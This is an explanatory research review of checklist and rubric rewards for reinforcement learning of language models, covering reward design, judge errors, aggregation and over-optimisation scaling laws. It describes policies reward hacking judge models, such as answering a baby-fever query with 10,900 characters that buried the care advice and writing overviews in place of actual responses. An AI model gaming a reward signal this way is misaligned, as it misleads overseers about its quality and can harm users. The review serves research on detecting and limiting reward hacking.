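# Checklist and rubric rewards for open-ended generation: do itemised criteria reduce reward hacking compared with holistic judgement?

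## The problem of rewarding answers that have no answer key

A rubric reward, or checklist reward, scores a language model's free-form writing during training. Another language model usually writes a list of requirements for each prompt, and a judge model checks the answer against the list. The score, which training tries to increase, is the weighted share of requirements that the answer meets. Developers use such scores where no program can mark an answer right or wrong, as with medical advice, essays and long explanations. The usual alternative is to ask the judge for one overall rating. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe argues that detailed rubrics make a judge more reliable and so leave less room for a model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

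### Training by score

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but often doesn't do what the user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the remedy that became standard. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, on these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored each one, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the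 original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

That last step is reinforcement learning, and researchers call the model being trained the "policy". The policy receives a score for its answer instead of seeing a correct one. Training then makes whatever raised the score more likely, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Many rubric experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO drops the extra model that an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains to estimate how much reward to expect, and which is about as large as the policy itself. Instead, it samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose four answers score 0.9,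 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their adjusted scores are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give the same result, so a small quirk of the judge can steer training as strongly as a large difference in quality. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no reward signal to learn from. GRPO also limits the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. This drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities over answers move away from the reference model's.

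### Where a program can do the marking

In mathematics and programming, a program can score answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model puts its final answer to a maths problem in a box, and a rule compares it with the known result. For code, a compiler runs the submission against prepared test cases. Training with only these rewards and an equally weighted one for correct formatting raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developer, DeepSeek-AI, kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had found that models could exploit them in large training runs.

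Most of what people ask language models for has no known correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, labelling 45.6% as requests to generate text, 11.2% as brainstorming and 2.6% as questions to answer from a supplied text. No test suite can check the response to one of the paper's example prompts, which asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

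Medical answers are also hard to score against an answer key, even though medicine has facts to check. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the quality of a medical or scientific answer depends on correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning all at once. An answer to a question about sudden chest pain might name the likely cause correctly but leave the advice to call an ambulance until late in the reply, or it might open with that advice and get the physiology wrong. Two good doctors would write different replies, so neither reply could serve as a text that other answers must match word for word. Older automatic metrics tried a looser version of this by counting the words an answer shares with a reference text, and Wolfe notes that they tend to agree poorly with human preferences.

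### One number for the whole answer

When an answer can't be checked exactly, training has to rely on a judgement of it. The simplest kind is holistic, meaning a single verdict on the whole answer.

A learned reward model, as in Ouyang and colleagues' work, learns its standard from thousands of comparisons, without anyone writing that standard down. For the helpfulness part of its training, DeepSeek-AI collected 66,000 pairs of answers and used one of its earlier models to choose the better answer in each. It queried that model four times per pair, randomly assigned the positions of the two answers, discarded pairs without a clear winner, and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset. It took these steps to keep the reward model from favouring answers that were long or came first.

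The other holistic methods prompt a capable language model to act as judge, without special training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the judge explains its reasoning and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A variant adds a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model. In the version used in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge must compare the response with the reference and identify mistakes before rating it. The reference matters most on factual questions the judge couldn't answer by itself. The judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one, which avoids having to define what each score means.

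Judges of this kind agree with people fairly often, but their errors are systematic. Wolfe lists preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position and for the judge's own writing, along with trouble grading answers to problems the judge can't solve. These biases make a one-off evaluation less accurate, but they do more damage in training, because the algorithm repeatedly reinforces whichever of the policy's answers score well.

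### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Training maximises a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly at scale. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the quality stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that this is almost never the case. Across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions can be unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. In this strict sense nearly any useful reward can be hacked, including one based on a rubric, but rewards differ in how soon hacking happens and how much harm it does.

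Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the policy it started from. Over-optimisation is a looser term for training past the point where true quality peaks. If true quality rises from 0 to 10 during a run and then falls to 6, the run is over-optimised, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition of reward hacking because quality is still higher than at the start.

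DeepSeek-AI reported that while it trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose but performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. It therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the usual symptoms of reward hacking are wordy, confident answers that score well without helping more, and sometimes rare tokens repeated because they trigger a flaw in the reward model. People miss the problem because the training curve looks healthy throughout.

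The standard measurement of this pattern comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality throughout a long run would have required an enormous number of human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while, flattened, and then fell.

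For reinforcement learning they found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The constant α sets how well the early optimisation pays, and β sets how fast the returns decay. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). By d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out, the formula has the whole gain gone. Larger proxy models reached better gold scores, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence did not help in the way one might hope: it acted like stopping early, and at any given distance from the start the gold score was no better.

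Well-behaved random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues considered this explanation, the mildest one, in which the proxy equals the true score plus noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, so the true score rises less than the proxy suggests, but it should still keep rising. One natural candidate for the cause of the fall is a region of unusual answers where the proxy and the true score diverge, since optimisation would push the policy into it.

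*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Because of the logarithm, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million only about doubles the divergence up to which the achievable gain keeps growing.

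None of these experiments used a rubric, and their gold standards were also models. They show that optimising against a fixed, imperfect score helps only up to a point. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the same limit applies to rubric rewards, since the policy still learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it. Whether a list of criteria allows more optimisation before quality starts to fall depends on the kind of list-based reward.

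### Four reward designs

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) splits a rubric reward into the criteria the judge checks and the aggregation that turns its verdicts into one number. The general formula in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also separates these two components. Choices about the two components, together with the option of having no criteria, give four designs.

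| Design | Written criteria | What the judge returns | How the reward comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | None | One rating, say from 1 to 10 | The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Rubric-guided holistic score | Yes, all in view at once | One rating | The rating, rescaled; the judge does the weighing |
| Additive aggregation | Yes, each judged separately | Yes or no for each criterion | The weighted share of criteria met |
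| Grouped aggregation | Yes, sorted into a few groups | Yes or no for each group, with yes only if every criterion in it holds | The weighted share of groups met |

If the chest-pain question has six equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets all of them except telling the reader to call an ambulance scores 5/6, or 0.83, under additive aggregation. Grouped aggregation, with two groups of three criteria, gives it 0.5 because the group with the missing advice scores zero. A judge giving a rubric-guided holistic score isn't bound by a formula, so it could rate the whole answer 2 out of 10 because of the omission, or be more lenient. A judge without a rubric might not notice the omission.

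In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the additive version explicit aggregation and the rubric-guided holistic version implicit aggregation. They also observe that exact checking is a special case of the additive version, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can verify.

Claims that rubrics beat holistic judgement usually rest on comparing an additive rubric score with a plain holistic score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that splitting instructions into independently checkable items consistently outperforms scalar reward models. That comparison changes at least three things at once: the judge is given written criteria, it considers them one at a time, and a fixed sum replaces its own weighing. If a policy trained on the additive score is better, any of these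 changes could be responsible. The written criteria could even be helping while the fixed sum does harm.

A rubric can also give the judge extra knowledge. The models that wrote Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics were given reference answers, so a judge using one of these rubrics has indirect access to an expert's solution, which a judge giving only a 1 to 10 rating lacks. Gunjal and colleagues also trained one policy on ratings against the reference answer itself, which is a much fairer comparison. Because they trained policies with both ways of using the rubric as well, their experiment can separate some of these factors.

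Experiments can test which reward design keeps the score tracking quality longest at equal training effort. Equal effort means that the starting policy, prompts, judge, algorithm and number of updates are the same, and only the reward design differs. Quality has to be measured by something the policy never trained against, such as human experts or a stronger judge. The peak level of quality matters as much as when it occurs, because a policy that barely changes during training will never show a gap between score and quality, but it won't improve much either.

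## How a checklist reward is written, scored and added up

Projects differ in how they write the criteria, collect the judge's verdicts and combine those verdicts into a single number, the coverage score. The "rubric rewards" described in two papers may therefore be quite different training signals.

### Where the criteria come from

Asking experts is the most expensive way to get good criteria. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, or roughly ten per conversation. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of one rubric, for answering a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. Direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture earns 9 points. Advice to text less and call more earns 6. An answer loses 5 points for failing to recommend professional help if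 headaches, tingling, weakness or numbness develop.

Training needs rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts, and few teams can pay physicians to write that many. In Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model each question with its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Each criterion also had a label of essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake or omission).

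One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours of treatment for severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents and recommends starting with about 150. GPT-4o turned this into seven criteria, including using the right formula, recommending about 150, and explaining why treatment starts with only a partial correction. A judge with little medical knowledge can check for the number 150. But it will also fail an answer that recommends a different, defensible dose, and any error in the reference answer will carry over into the rubric.

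A reference answer sometimes supplies little of the rubric. One chemistry question in the same collection is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and its reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. o3-mini produced seven criteria from that sentence, including ones on polarity and solubility constants. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the reference answer would score only about 0.36 on its own rubric, because it names the right solvent and avoids the listed pitfall but explains nothing. The question also includes the word "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and one of the important criteria requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work.

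In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead derived their checklists from bad answers. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), counts something as a requirement if an answer would fail without it. Four small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) first answer the instruction, with varying success. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads their answers, writes yes/no questions covering the possible failures, and rates each question's importance from 0 to 100. The team did this for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

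They compared these checklists with ones that the large model wrote from the instruction alone. When they graded checklists for 50 instructions by hand, the failure-based ones scored 90 against 68 for keeping to one requirement per item, and 82 against 74 for comprehensiveness. GPT-4o, grading checklists for 500 instructions, also rated the failure-based ones better overall, but slightly less comprehensive (65 against 69). So the approach seems to produce items that keep more closely to one requirement each, but the evidence that it covers more of the important requirements is mixed.

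Rubric criteria can also come from comparing two answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, showed a model a preferred and a rejected answer and asked which criteria would explain the preference. One prompt was to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both are negative, so the explicit rule in the prompt can't separate them. Comparing them yields a further principle, that the rewrite should keep the original meaning apart from the negation. Liu and colleagues then had the model use the finished rubric to choose between the two answers, and discarded the rubric if the choice was wrong. This filter removes rubrics that fail on a known comparison, but it can't show how a rubric will score the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces during training.

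Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, combined several of these ideas to produce rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. A model writes criteria from the prompt, a reference answer and a set of general rules for good rubrics. The reference answer keeps the criteria from becoming generic.
2. Several models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write competing lists, and a model merges them to offset the blind spots of any one author.
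3. A model compares two answers that already score well and writes harder criteria, which the better answer should pass and the other should fail. A check that code is correct might become a check that it handles edge cases in linear time.

The generation prompt allows 3 to 25 criteria, but the medical and writing rubrics average more than 30. This is partly because the model is told to merge two criteria only if their meaning is completely identical, and the final stage then adds more criteria. When merged criteria have different weights, the model is told to keep the higher one.

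### What a good criterion has to do

All these projects ask for roughly the same properties, and each property guards against a particular failure.

An *atomic* criterion tests one thing. A criterion with two parts, such as "explains the cause and recommends a scan", can lead the judge to give full credit to an answer that does only one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion but three stronger judges all refused to. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. Viswanathan and colleagues wanted atomic criteria because earlier work suggested that giving undeserved reward often harms training more than withholding deserved reward.

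A *self-contained* criterion includes whatever the judge needs to know. An example criterion in Gunjal and colleagues' instructions gives the non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for ureteric stones. If the criterion were just "Names the best scan", the judge would have to work out which scan that is. This matters because training often uses a cheap judge, such as GPT-4o-mini in RaR, to score a large number of answers.

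A *comprehensive* list covers everything that makes an answer good, including safety and the absence of errors. Qualities and faults missing from the list don't affect the policy's reward, and some faults are easy to forget because a decent writer would never commit them.

*Weights* keep trivial items from counting as much as vital ones. In Gunjal and colleagues' prompt, weights are whole numbers from 1 to 5, or −1 or −2 for pitfalls. In training, they replaced these with fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

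These aims conflict. Splitting requirements into atomic items and covering everything produces long lists, in which each item has a small share of the total and neighbouring items overlap. Li and colleagues print a rubric for a case in which a patient's foot turns red when it touches the floor after ankle surgery. An answer earns 10 points for naming gravity-dependent blood flow and changes in circulation after surgery as the likely cause, and 8 more for describing how blood pools when the foot hangs down. One good paragraph would earn both scores. Their rules call for independent criteria, but a merging step that keeps every near-duplicate makes that harder to achieve.

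### How the judge decides

Most rubric rewards use yes/no verdicts. In Li and colleagues' system, the judge receives the conversation and one criterion, writes a short explanation, and returns "true" or "false". If the criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, but it needn't include every example in a list introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". In the grading prompt's example, an answer that mentions only cramps meets a criterion about the unpleasant stomach effects of iron tablets, such as nausea, vomiting and constipation.

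That exception is sensible, because an answer shouldn't fail over one missing example, but it also makes some criteria much easier to meet than they look. The ankle rubric gives 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, "such as" severe pain, rapid swelling, a cold or blue foot, fever and several others, and an answer with two of them might well earn all 10.

Judging one criterion per call is slow. Li and colleagues sample eight answers to each prompt, so a rubric of 30 criteria can require 240 judgements before the policy is updated on that prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues put the entire rubric into one call and ask for a separate verdict on every item. When they tried grading each criterion in isolation on medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. That suggests separate calls add little accuracy when each criterion already gets its own verdict.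 But the answers in that test came from GPT-4 models that had never trained against these judges, so we can't tell from it which arrangement is harder to exploit.

The choice of judge matters more. Li and colleagues compared models' verdicts with human verdicts on 940 criteria, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.58 and a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.74. Larger judges, with up to 235 billion parameters, did only slightly better, reaching at most 0.80. For training, they chose gpt-oss-120B, partly because the largest model took several times as long to respond.

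A yes/no verdict discards the judge's degree of confidence and can give a barely adequate explanation the same score as an excellent one. Shan and Shao write that binary checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and that criteria with several described levels offer a middle way. Viswanathan and colleagues have their judge rate each item from 0 to 100. Because single ratings vary, they sample 25 and take the mean. Grading their training data this way took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 40 hours with five ratings per item.

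Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how much information yes/no verdicts lose. They used a dataset with a true label for every criterion and checked how often a judge's scores correctly ordered a whole group of answers by the number of criteria each truly met. Yes/no verdicts from Mistral-7B got the order entirely right in 31% of groups, compared with 75% when they used the same judge's relative confidence in "yes" over "no". Much of the gap comes from ties, since two answers with the same number of yes verdicts can't be ordered correctly if one actually meets more criteria. Mistral-7B is a weak judge by current standards, and a stronger one would make fewer mistakes. The study also measured fidelity to the rubric, not whether the finer scores track quality better.

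Some requirements need no judgement. Language models are poor at checking whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, but a program can do it perfectly. For such items, Viswanathan and colleagues have a model write a small Python function, with instructions to decline unless the code would check the requirement exactly. They score a pass as 100 and a fail as 0, then average that score with the judge's rating. Li and colleagues use either a program or the judge for each criterion, never both.

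Averaging the program's score with the judge's can help when the program is less exact than intended. In one of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one response was a jumble of Spanish, Chinese and stray symbols. The program accepted it as Spanish and gave it 100, while the judge gave it 0. But averaging can also weaken a correct program score. If a text breaks an exact rule and the program gives it 0, but the judge misses the error and gives it 90, the item still earns 45.

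Criteria about faults cause the most confusion. An answer meets a *presence criterion* by including something and an *absence criterion* by avoiding a fault. Rubrics often write an absence criterion as a description of the fault and give it negative points. The judge must then return "true" when the answer has the fault, and the grading prompts include several worked examples to explain this. For the neck-pain criterion above, the judge has to return "true" if the answer does *not* recommend seeking help. Li and colleagues eventually dropped negative criteria. Their model scored 66.2 on HealthBench after training with positive criteria only and 63.2 after training with penalties as well, a difference they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative items. Dropping penalties is risky, because the rubric can then discourage a fault only if someone rewrites it as something to avoid.

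### Turning verdicts into one number

The basic formula is a weighted average. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, the coverage score is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Dividing by the total weight puts the scores for every prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the length of its rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues use the same average, with their ratings in place of the ones and zeros. They sample two answers per prompt, keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and mark the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then train the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO, so the training uses only the order of the two scores.

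Scoring penalties requires an extra rule, and two are in common use. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. Let p be the positive points an answer earns and n the penalty points it incurs.

- *Credit for avoidance:* r = (p + N − n) / (P + N). An answer earns points for every fault it doesn't have. Mahmoud and colleagues use this version.
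- *Subtraction:* r = (p − n) / P, with anything below zero raised to zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this version.

If the three neck-pain criteria were a complete rubric, P would be 15 and N would be 5. An answer that gave good posture advice but didn't mention texting or say when to seek help would score 9/20 (0.45) if avoiding a penalty earns credit, and 4/15 (0.27) if penalties are subtracted. Adding advice on when to seek help would raise these scores to 0.70 and 0.60.

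The two rules are nearly equivalent under GRPO. Before any clipping, the avoidance score equals the subtraction score multiplied by P/(P + N), plus the constant N/(P + N). GRPO's rescaling within each group removes both the multiplier and the constant, so only the clipping at zero can make a difference. A useless but harmless answer and a dangerous one may both fall below zero and be clipped to the same score, which leaves the policy with no signal favouring the harmless one.

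HealthBench subtracts points, but papers differ on when scores are clipped at zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official protocol lets single conversations score below zero and clips only the average across conversations. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of every response. Two conversations scoring −0.4 and 0.8 would average 0.2 by the first method and 0.4 by the second, so published HealthBench scores aren't comparable unless they use the same method.

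Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights in training by phrasing pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a yes earns 0.9. But their published generation prompt tells the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate rubric has one that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If the judge received an item like that unchanged, with a weight of +0.9, a literal yes would reward the answer for leaving out the risk. The paper doesn't make clear whether someone reworded these items before training.

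The judge's errors also change how much each criterion counts in training. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score when an answer truly meets it, minus the average when the answer doesn't. For yes/no verdicts, this is the rate of correct acceptances minus the rate of false ones. A perfect judge has a gain of 1, and a judge that says yes at random has a gain of 0. The effective weight is the written weight times the gain, so an essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 and a gain of 0.3 counts the same as an optional one with a weight of 0.3 that the judge always gets right. For Mistral-7B, the average gain was 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across criteria.

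Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain reduced the share of groups in exactly the right order from 75% to 70%, even though they used the true labels, which a real training run wouldn't have. This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's random errors on the criteria it scores least reliably. Capping how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better.

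### A worked example

For example, a parent writes that their baby has a fever. Two answers, one short and one long, are scored on a rubric of six criteria with RaR's weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent medical care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks the baby's age | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to measure temperature | 0.3 | No | Yes |
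| Recommends fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids a drug that is dangerous for babies | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **3.9** | **2.6** | **2.9** |

The short answer scores 2.6/3.9, or 0.67. The long one scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, and wins, even though it never tells the parent to get urgent care. The judge made no mistake, and every criterion is reasonable. The urgent-care advice has the highest weight in the rubric, 1.0, but asking the baby's age and recommending fluids are together worth the same amount. The urgent-care weight would have to exceed 1.3 for the short answer to win.

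Longer rubrics make it easier to offset an important omission with points for lesser details. In the ankle rubric, the first twelve criteria alone are worth 88 points, including 10 for the urgent warning signs. A policy that left out those signs could make up the points by explaining that a cast weakens the muscles that pump blood (6 points) and that surgery can disturb the nerves controlling the blood vessels (5 points).

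Gunjal and colleagues' instructions define an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid. Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that an answer is acceptable only if it meets every requirement. Both definitions describe conditions that must all hold, yet both teams average the scores, so an answer can make up for failing any one condition by meeting others.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a real case like the fever prompt. A policy trained on an additive reward answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text.

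GRPO's rescaling can cancel the effect of the weights. Suppose the policy samples eight answers to the fever prompt, and the judge's verdicts are identical except that one answer also recommends fluids. Its score is higher by only 0.3/3.9, or 0.08. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer gets an adjusted score of about +2.6, and the others get about −0.4. The adjusted scores would have been the same if the extra item had been urgent care instead of fluids. The weights matter only when answers in a group differ on several criteria, so that gains on some have to be set against losses on others.

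With yes/no rubrics, all the answers in a group also tie fairly often, which leaves GRPO without a reward signal. An easy rubric gives every answer full marks, an impossible one gives every answer zero, and different answers can reach the same total by meeting different criteria. Li and colleagues added a third stage that writes harder criteria, partly to keep scores from saturating. Even the large model Qwen3-235B averages only about 0.6 on the resulting rubrics. Finer scores also break ties, though sometimes the differences are only noise in the judge's ratings.

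### Overviews instead of answers

In Viswanathan and colleagues' first experiments, models trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Given a request for a cover letter, for example, a model might write that the letter opens with the applicant's interest in the post, describes relevant experience and closes with a request for an interview. If the checklist only tests whether the text covers these points, a lenient judge could mark every item as satisfied even though the text isn't a letter.

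The researchers suspected reward hacking but don't report how often it happened. They noted that a 2023 project had met a similar problem and always added three hand-picked instructions to its reward model. They similarly added one "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100. Under this requirement, the response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. The prompt for grading individual items contains almost the same wording, so the judge receives a version of the requirement with every item.

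This criterion is holistic, although the reward is itemised. It also breaks the team's rule that each item be atomic, since it combines at least two questions. Both features are probably deliberate, because no list of specific points could cover every way a response might miss the purpose of a request.

The universal requirement's influence depends on the rest of the checklist. In one of the paper's examples, a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, the other five items have a combined importance of 420. The universal requirement adds 100, so it accounts for 19% of the score. An overview that got full marks on the other five items but none on the universal requirement would score 0.81. A genuine answer that met the universal requirement but covered only one effect of dyspraxia, in no logical order, would score lower, at 0.67.

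## What theory predicts about itemised and overall scores

The first argument for itemised criteria is that they make the judge's task easier. To rate a medical answer from 1 to 10, a judge has to work out what a good answer would contain, notice what is missing, decide how much each fault matters and combine all of that into one number. Checking whether the answer tells a parent to seek urgent care mostly requires reading it. A model that is cheap to run can often do this check even if it can't rate the whole answer reliably.

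Asking about each criterion separately also limits how much a judge's overall impression affects the individual scores. When people rate several qualities of the same person or text, their general opinion tends to influence every rating. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and language models show it too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and found that a common impression influenced the sub-scores a model gave in a single call. Scoring each dimension in its own call halved the effect. For the same reason, the main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave the judge one criterion at a time.

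Itemising should also limit the influence of irrelevant features such as tone. A confident tone can raise an overall rating by any amount the scale allows, but it can change a yes/no verdict only where the verdict was close. Suppose a rubric has 30 equal criteria and an answer plainly meets or plainly fails 24 of them. Tone can then change at most six verdicts, which together make up a fifth of the maximum score.

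### How far averaging goes

Averaging several verdicts should cancel some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge scores K equally weighted criteria, each score contains an error with variance s², and the errors on any two criteria have correlation r. The average error then has a variance of

(Ks² + K(K − 1)rs²) / K² = rs² + (1 − r)s²/K.

An overall score can be computed by averaging the scores on separate criteria, each with error variance s² and with correlation r between the errors of any two. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and averaging ten criteria cuts the variance to 0.1s². If r is 0.2, ten criteria cut it to 0.28s², thirty cut it to about 0.23s², and no number of criteria gets it below 0.2s².

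Each error is the sum of a part shared by every item on a given answer and a part specific to one item. Averaging over many items mostly removes the item-specific part but leaves the shared part. The shared part is the judge's bias for or against the answer as a whole, perhaps because the answer sounds expert, and its variance is rs².

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, carry the same calculation through to wrong decisions. In their model, m criteria each vote +1 or −1 on which of two answers is better. Each has an average edge μ towards the right choice, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ with the others. The probability that the total picks the worse answer is at most

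exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])).

This bound shrinks towards zero as m grows if there is no correlation, but otherwise levels off at exp(−μ²/(2σ²ρ)). The calculation also assumes that every criterion has a positive edge, and a criterion that favours worse answers makes the total less accurate. To address the correlation, Shen and colleagues give less weight to criteria whose scores move together. But scores also move together because good answers tend to be good in several ways, and it's impossible to distinguish this from a bias the judge applies to every item using unlabelled scores alone.

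A developer could average without a rubric by requesting the overall rating ten times. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls soon gave stable scores, but these were still less accurate than a second trained human's on three of the four English essay sets. Averaging repeated answers to the same question leaves most of the bias in place. Answers to ten different questions should have less correlated errors, so the benefit of itemising depends on how far it lowers r.

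*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on how correlated the errors are. Zhu built short science answers from known parts, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was certain. Answers that lacked an item often had a sentence on a related point from the same sub-topic instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 of these answers on ten items each. It wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing items and wrongly rejected 0.1% of the present ones. The errors clustered by question and within answers, and five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes.

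*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each verdict on an answer could be predicted from the other verdicts on that answer. When one answer passed a criterion and another failed it, these predictions identified the passing answer about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that verdicts on different items have something in common, which could be real quality, judge bias or both.

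Training makes the shared part of the error a bigger problem than such figures suggest. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, so that reward hacking appears as growth in the bias term. Averaging over items reduces noise but not a bias that all items share, and the policy can learn to write answers that increase that bias. A correlation measured on ordinary answers may therefore be too low for the answers that appear late in training.

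### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) presents the main theoretical argument linking rubrics to over-optimisation. The argument concerns where on the quality scale a reward's errors occur.

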